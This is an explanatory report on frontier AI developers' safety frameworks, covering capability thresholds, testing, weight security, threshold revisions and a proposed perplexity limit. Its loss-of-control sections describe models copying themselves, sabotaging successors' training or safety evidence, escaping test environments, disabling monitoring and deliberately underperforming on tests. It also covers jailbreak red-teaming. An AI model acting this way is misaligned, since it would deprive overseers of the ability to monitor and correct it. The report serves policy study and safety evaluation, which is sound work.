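# Frontier AI safety frameworks: their capability thresholds, their effect on releases, and their use as competitive or industrial-policy tools

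## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities in a model would call for stronger safeguards, and how the company will decide whether to keep training or release a model that has one. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. They did so voluntarily, although legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built some of the same ideas into law.

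### The models and the dangers

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write software, answer expert questions in chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term in this loose sense. A model soon loses this status as more capable ones are released.

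Most frameworks cover a short list of severe harms. One is the use of biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is mainly about expertise. A trained biologist could probably build a dangerous weapon already, but most people could not. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, raised the possibility of a future model making that expertise widely available by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The people without it normally still have a search engine and textbooks.

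Cyberattacks are the other main form of misuse, and a less hypothetical one. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, has the model. The thief can then undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and run it without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers.

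Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This can happen without a malicious user. METR gave the example of a model that could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. With even a few human helpers, such a system might be impractical to shut down. Developers also watch for models that can do AI research at the level of a human expert, because capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could build safeguards for them.

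### If-then commitments

The basic unit of a framework is a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

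Safety frameworks are attractive partly for political reasons, because people who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming can sign the same promise without first settling the argument. Those who expect such models soon think the promise will bring real protections within a year or two, while those who never expect them think it will require little more than a round of tests.

This approach depends heavily on the tests. If they miss a dangerous ability, the promised response is never triggered, and if they constantly raise false alarms, the company has a strong reason to ignore them. METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoid both failures. It therefore proposed that a good policy include more than thresholds. The policy would state the limits beyond which scaling becomes unsafe, the protections needed, how testing will be done, and what the company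 will do if protections lag, including pausing. It would also give outsiders some way to check that the company follows the policy.

### Origin and spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising several parties on such policies before any were published. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, and METR published its own account of the idea a week later. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures.

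OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three frameworks differed in how tightly they bound the company. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical and said it would deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind named its critical capabilities but did not say which safeguards each one required. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that this left the company to choose safeguards case by case.

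Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to publish frameworks. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Under the text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories should set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But the commitments are voluntary, the companies define the thresholds themselves, and they may withhold details from the public if disclosure would reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

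The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to a November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). By then, four more organisations had signed, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows which companies had a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

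The twelve documents vary in how demanding they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures against misuse in all twelve and protection of model weights in eleven. Only nine had capability thresholds, which are the "if" in an if-then commitment. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

No later full count seems to exist, and the documents keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. Williams and Freund describe that change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, and trace the frameworks' influence on legislation in California, New York and the EU.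 By July 2026, with legal deadlines approaching in America and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued new or fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that the frameworks still had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

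### One case, from threshold to release

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it, and the worry is biological weapons.

The company should have written its threshold well before this point. In Karnofsky's example for the Carnegie Endowment, a model reaches the threshold if its advice, in a back-and-forth conversation, could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company itself adopts the wording. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model behind each threshold, which describes how the harm would come about. The Seoul signatories promised to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

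The next step is to test the model. Testers can't safely run the most direct experiment, which would give determined amateurs the model, basic equipment and plenty of time, and see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group without the model. They can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or they can quickly test the model with biology exam questions. These questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be one. Testers also have to try to get the model's best performance, because a different prompt or an extra tool can reveal an ability that a less thorough test would miss. Company staff do most of this work, sometimes alongside outside evaluators, and they advise on the result but don't decide it.

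The developer's leadership then makes the determination, the formal decision that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it. The third outcome has been very important in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Some frameworks plan for this uncertainty with a buffer, under which the company acts when a model nears the threshold rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed.

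Some safeguards protect against misuse through the company's own service, and others protect the model's weights from theft. The first group includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and closing accounts. Engineers and security staff build the safeguards, and a "red team" of people acting as attackers tries to defeat them, usually with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the model's refusals. If the red team finds no weakness, the result is less reassuring the less time and access the team had.

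The final step is the release decision. The developer assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It may present this assessment as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Some companies instead assess marginal risk, meaning the danger their model adds to what other models and technologies already pose. Leadership can then release the model to everyone, offer it only to approved users, or hold it back.

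Who signs off depends on the company. NVIDIA's framework calls for approval from a business unit leader at its second-highest risk score and from an independent committee at its highest. It suggests the company's own AI ethics committee for the latter. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. According to Williams and Freund, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the published risk assessment if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. All of these people work inside the company or its governing bodies. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

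### Who gains from a safety rule

When legislators borrow safety rules that companies wrote for themselves, those companies have an opportunity to benefit. Economists distinguish several ways this can happen.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or some of its firms shape public rules to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A firm that raises rivals' costs gains an advantage through a rule or practice that burdens competitors more than itself. It may benefit even if its own costs rise too. This doesn't require state action, since a private contract or an industry standard can have the same effect. Industrial policy is government action meant to strengthen chosen domestic industries or firms against foreign ones. The government pursues its own aims, and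 the firms that benefit may not have asked for help.

A safety rule can protect the public and also give large companies an advantage, as American toy safety law did. In 2008, after recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress required makers of children's products to have them tested by independent laboratories. Testing does catch lead, which harms children, but a test costs about as much for fifty wooden trains as for half a million plastic ones. The rule therefore burdened small workshops far more than Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law. The regulator later approved Mattel's own laboratories to do the testing. In 2011 Congress eased the testing burden on small-batch makers but kept the limits on lead, so at least some of the advantage to large companies had not been necessary to protect children.

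A firm's gain from a rule is weak evidence about its motives, because a developer that sincerely fears biological weapons would support mandatory testing, and so would one that only wanted to burden smaller rivals. Conduct against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a launch or adding a safeguard that drives away paying customers, is stronger evidence. Whether the rule works is a separate question that depends on the harm it prevents, and a rule that a company backed for cynical reasons can still prevent a great deal of harm.

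The frameworks' designers wanted companies to profit from safety. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers would compete on the strength of their safeguards. If the companies with the best safeguards profited from them, the plan would be working. METR likewise hoped from the start that voluntary policies would serve as a trial run for regulation, though it expected outsiders to demand higher standards than the companies had set for themselves. A law that resembles a company's framework is therefore what the designers intended, but it looks like regulatory capture if it requires only what the largest companies already do and shuts out others without improving safety.

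We can ask of any framework what its thresholds are, whether they change the company's decisions, and whom they benefit. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. A company might set demanding thresholds but never declare that a model has crossed one, or it might delay a dangerous model for good reasons and also benefit commercially from the delay.

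## How the frameworks define capability thresholds

Frameworks usually define a capability threshold in a sentence or two, as something a model could do or help someone do. To apply it, a developer has to decide whom the model would be helping, what help that person would have without it, how much damage could follow, and what the developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. Developers answer these questions differently, so the same model could cross one developer's threshold but not another's.

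Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to be the latest version. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the 2025 thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards at each stage from research to public release, and its headings follow those stages rather than thresholds.

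OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds in each domain. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development.

Google derives its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the Critical levels, in case a model reaches a Critical level before the next full assessment.

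Anthropic's framework has four capability thresholds. For each one, it lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt and the often more demanding protections it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Tracked: same actors, significant but not severe harm |
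| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a human | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this across many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
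| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | High: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate any Google team working on AI capabilities |
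| Loss of control | Has enough trust, access and cunning that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible | No threshold; OpenAI studies several related abilities | Tracked: is stealthy and aware enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold since 2025 | Critical (exploratory): can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

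The other large American developers covered similar domains in their 2025 frameworks. Amazon set thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft rated models low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. xAI relied more on test scores, for instance requiring that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests, which measures how well the model refuses rather than what it can do. Meta and xAI have since issued newer versions.

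### Security levels

Several of these thresholds call for protection of the model's weights, and both Google and Anthropic describe the protection with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND published the scale in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five levels corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
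- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state hacking units.
- SL5: those same units' highest-priority operations.

Google uses RAND's goals for each security level but doesn't bind itself to RAND's list of concrete measures. It has also defined its own level, 2+, which builds on SL2 with defences against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. These could include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends 2+ for all its misuse thresholds, level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate it.

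These are recommendations to the industry as well as to Google. The company considers them of limited use unless every frontier developer follows them, because a thief would target the least protected laboratory. Google may therefore use weaker security if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. It may also do so if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

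### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic define the less capable attacker by skill. OpenAI describes a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. Google defines the attacker by resources, so its "low to medium resourced actors" could include a trained biologist with little money. Google's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI leaves to a separate research programme and Anthropic excludes.

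The thresholds also depend on what an attacker could do without the model. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google's is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is a world in which the best AI models are those from 2023. Anthropic gives no baseline year for known weapons.

A fixed baseline matters because the danger can build up slowly. If each year's model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by one percentage point, a developer that always compares its new model with last year's may never consider the increase significant. A developer with a fixed baseline would see that the chance had risen by six points after six years. Amazon's 2025 framework was vulnerable to this problem because it compared a model with other publicly available research and tools, which improve whenever a competitor releases something.

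OpenAI's framework specifies the amount of harm most clearly, defining "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is higher and covers those that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Google puts no number on "severe", so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had misapplied its definition.

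Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons involves a more capable attacker, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team would normally still need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and test the weapon and work out how to produce and spread it. A model crosses the threshold if it can do that specialist's job. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if an expert could use it to create something new, or if it could do this without any human when connected to laboratory equipment.

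Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security controls and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires a safety case before wide release.

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain the protections it calls ASL-3, which include automated filters, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests and to share the most worrying scenarios with policymakers. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

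### Cyberattacks

The cyber thresholds describe the attacker less clearly. OpenAI focuses on how much of an attack a model can automate, so the user could be almost anyone. A model at the High threshold removes a bottleneck that currently limits the number of attacks, such as the need for skilled labour to find exploitable flaws. OpenAI gives no baseline year for this threshold. However, it tracks a danger only if people could not already cause it with existing tools, and it again suggests 2021 as the baseline for those tools.

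A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, of any severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI is also concerned about its own infrastructure, because a model that could break out of its test environment or disable the company's monitoring would make every other risk harder to track. At the High level, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against the model itself before using it on a large scale internally, in addition to safeguards against outside users.

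Google recommends only security level 2+ for a model that crosses its cyber threshold. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and concludes that stronger security probably isn't worth the "costs to innovation". This could be right, but Google doesn't estimate the damage or the costs, and developers have a commercial interest in spending less on security and doing research faster.

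Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, so hacking ability alone doesn't trigger anything under it. A model good at hacking might still cross the threshold for sabotage or automated research. This is a significant difference from OpenAI, which made its first Critical designation in the cyber domain.

### Automated AI research

With automated research the danger is speed, so the baseline is a normal rate of progress, and the companies define it very differently.

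Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for AI progress to go twice as fast as both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The second route also requires that automation, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly explain much of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

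A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and also finds better methods that get three times as much out of each unit of it. Together, these make a ninefold "effective scaleup":

3 × 3 = 9

A second normal year multiplies this by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81

The developer makes two years of progress in one at double the normal rate. Because this kind of progress compounds, the developer needs roughly an 81-fold scaleup in that year, rather than an 18-fold one.

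Doubling researchers' output would fall well short of this. Anthropic explains that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, and its own numbers can be used to illustrate the point. Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, and suppose, generously, that methods then improve twice as fast. Efficiency would rise ninefold in the year instead of threefold. But computing power would still only triple, because chips and data centres don't arrive sooner when researchers write code faster. The total is:

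9 × 3 = 27

This is one and a half years of normal progress. To reach 81 while computing power only tripled, the developer would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which means methods would have to improve three times as fast as usual. Even doubled output might speed up methods by less than I have assumed, since researchers would have twice as many ideas to test but not twice as many computers to test them on.

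OpenAI sets its High level much lower, at a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Its Critical level is much higher and requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained period of several months in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Because progress compounds, the gap between Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate and OpenAI's of five times is larger than it looks. If normal progress is ninefold a year, three months produce a scaleup of about 1.7 times at the normal rate, 3 times at Anthropic's doubled rate and nearly 16 times at OpenAI's fivefold rate. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI measures generations of models rather than effective scaleup, but progress would still reach Anthropic's threshold much earlier. OpenAI would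 act later but would then halt development, which Anthropic does not promise to do in all circumstances.

Google has one level for a model that "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a model that can replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. It gives no figure for "substantially". The first level requires that the acceleration has already happened, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones.

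At this point Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work, check its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and pursue ambitious security research. Its recommendation to the industry includes restrictions on what employees, even the chief executive, can do with internal models.

### Loss of control and manipulation

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns sabotage that the model itself could carry out and that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. The most likely setting at first is an AI company's own research, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence used to judge their safety. Because the threshold depends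 partly on use, the same model could cross it inside a laboratory and stay below it as a customer-service assistant.

Google's Tracked level also concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. The level applies if Google can't rule out that the model would undermine human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, and if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI has no such threshold. It lists abilities such as deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards as "Research Categories", which it studies until it can define and measure the danger well enough.

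Of the three, only Google has a threshold for manipulation. It calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only modest security, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

### How the companies have rewritten their thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for stronger safeguards if a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought the abilities it first described were dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. The current policy has no separate replication threshold.

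OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It split its old "model autonomy" category, keeping formal thresholds for AI self-improvement and moving replication to its research list. It moved replication because it thought its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

The same revision removed persuasion, one of the four dangers in OpenAI's original 2023 framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under the new criteria, a danger needs a threshold only if its harm is felt immediately or can't be remedied, and persuasion does not fit that description well. Google, by contrast, added its manipulation threshold five months later. It used the slowness of the harm as a reason for lighter security rather than for having no threshold.

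Anthropic has changed its biology thresholds too. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, which now concerns whether a model could stand in for a specialist missing from a well-resourced team. Anthropic said it made the change to match the threat of concern more closely. It isn't obvious whether the revised threshold is easier or harder to cross, because the attacker no longer has to be a state but the model has to match some of the best specialists in the world.

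The research threshold has changed most often. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two, one part for automating entry-level research and the other for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 rewrite included the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress itself. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its normal rate, but AI tools doubled it and brought it back to normal. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on this ground, even though AI would be responsible for half of all progress, because the overall rate had not risen. It conceded that the start of runaway self-improvement had been hard to define in a usable way.

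These changes leave companies open to the accusation that they revise thresholds when their models get close to crossing them, and the timing sometimes supports it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a rewritten policy two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. In both later clarifications, Anthropic chose the more demanding reading of the remaining threshold.

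An earlier change affected the safeguards rather than a threshold. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, and eight days later it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an insider who put the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

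The defence of revising the thresholds is that the early definitions were guesses. Nobody in 2023 had seen a model capable of much independent work, and a company that finds it has been measuring the wrong thing should change the measurement. For example, a model that can copy itself onto a rented server is worrying mainly if it can then do serious damage, and other thresholds cover much of that damage. OpenAI's similar decision gives this argument some support, but the two companies' decisions are not fully independent evidence, because they are competitors who both benefit from a looser rule.

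The companies have also tightened some of their rules. Google's 2026 revision added a lower tier of thresholds and raised its recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Before Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold, it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The threshold's main protection, a case that the model would not pursue dangerous goals, therefore no longer depended on a model crossing it.

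Anthropic's November announcement is the best evidence against the simple charge that companies will never let themselves cross their own thresholds. A company determined to avoid that could have pointed to its current models and waited. OpenAI likewise placed Astra at Critical under the old text while already rewriting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite followed Astra's approach to that level, so the next version will show whether OpenAI keeps a threshold that has become burdensome.

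I find the defence convincing for replication and much less convincing for the insider change. The research threshold falls between the two. Its definition really was ambiguous, but Anthropic resolved the ambiguity itself, and a stricter reading would have placed more demands on it. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, which lets outsiders see what changed. It could also report, for a year or so, whether its models would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one.

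A company can also change what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it wouldn't honor, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### A threshold based on perplexity

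On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed thresholds that all frontier developers would share. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit and not exceed it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example he gave of a milestone was a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

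Language models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text it hasn't trained on and record the probability it assigns to each token that comes next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

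OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on the company's internal code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once scores fell below 0.8, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

That uncertainty is the main reason he wants the measure. The existing thresholds name particular dangers, so developers can test only for abilities they have already thought of. A limit on perplexity would also apply to a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated. It would work regardless of how much of the research AI had done, so developers would not need to separate AI's contribution from everything else, which Anthropic has had trouble doing.

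A perplexity score doesn't identify any danger, which is its weakness as a threshold. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about where to stop. He didn't propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

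That caution is justified because perplexity measures what a model learns in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. It doesn't measure what developers add later, including the training that teaches models to reason step by step. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The later model is far more capable. A perplexity limit alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, and a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models through later training.

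Comparing models from different laboratories is harder still, because each laboratory divides text into tokens in its own way. Two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's system divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, the first model's loss is 0.80 per token and the second's is 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, that is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model close to OpenAI's recent breakthroughs, even though neither model is better than the other.

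In a statement that thezvi reproduced, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that companies divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for everyone. In the example, both models would score about 0.29 bits per byte. This solves the problem of tokens, but the companies would still need to agree on a text. OpenAI's private code may resemble its own models' training data more than a competitor's. If OpenAI published the code to make the test fair, the code could end up in everyone's training data and stop being a test of prediction.

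Even OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. thezvi noted a concern that the company changed how it divides text with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the earlier scores. There is also little test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's chart might partly be a measurement artefact.

Publishing the scores hurt OpenAI commercially by giving competitors a clearer picture of its progress. OpenAI argues that shared limits would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Once the leaders reached the agreed limit, nobody could overtake them, but companies further back could catch up. Without a proposed number, it's impossible to tell which companies would benefit most.

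Microsoft has published the only directly comparable result so far. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses the same tokens and had OpenAI's permission to use the test text, which Suleyman called a special case. thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish scores too, but thought securities rules might prevent Anthropic from doing so until after 14 December, when the quiet period following its stock-market listing ends.

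## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold describes what someone could do with a model in the real world. Tests measure something narrower, such as how many questions the model answers correctly, and the developer has to infer from the results what the model would make possible in practice. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than failing is that it lacks one, so there can be a long period when a developer can no longer rule out the ability but hasn't shown that the model has it.

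Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold, while testing whether the model might also need the next level of safeguards.

Full testing began when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up. Effective compute counts both computing power and better methods. Staff then had to identify the likely routes to harm, test for the skills each route required, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.

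### Gathering the evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity. For biology, these might be questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. For AI research, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. This was one of five tasks METR used during ten business days of access before the model's release. Proxy tasks are easy to repeat on each new model, but a contest with fixed rules doesn't test the ability to decide which problem to work on, which is part of a research job.

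Expert red-teaming is less uniform than multiple-choice testing. Specialists question the model at length and judge whether its advice would get an attacker past the steps where amateurs usually fail. They can notice a confidently stated error that would ruin the whole attempt, which a multiple-choice score would hide. But two specialists may disagree, and both may have forgotten what beginners find difficult.

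Uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with a control group who don't, come closest to measuring what the weapons thresholds describe. The groups tend to be small because the trials need willing participants, and the trials have to stop well short of making a weapon.

To get a model's best performance in these tests, Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model, and therefore to test versions without the safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, including expert prompts, further training, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

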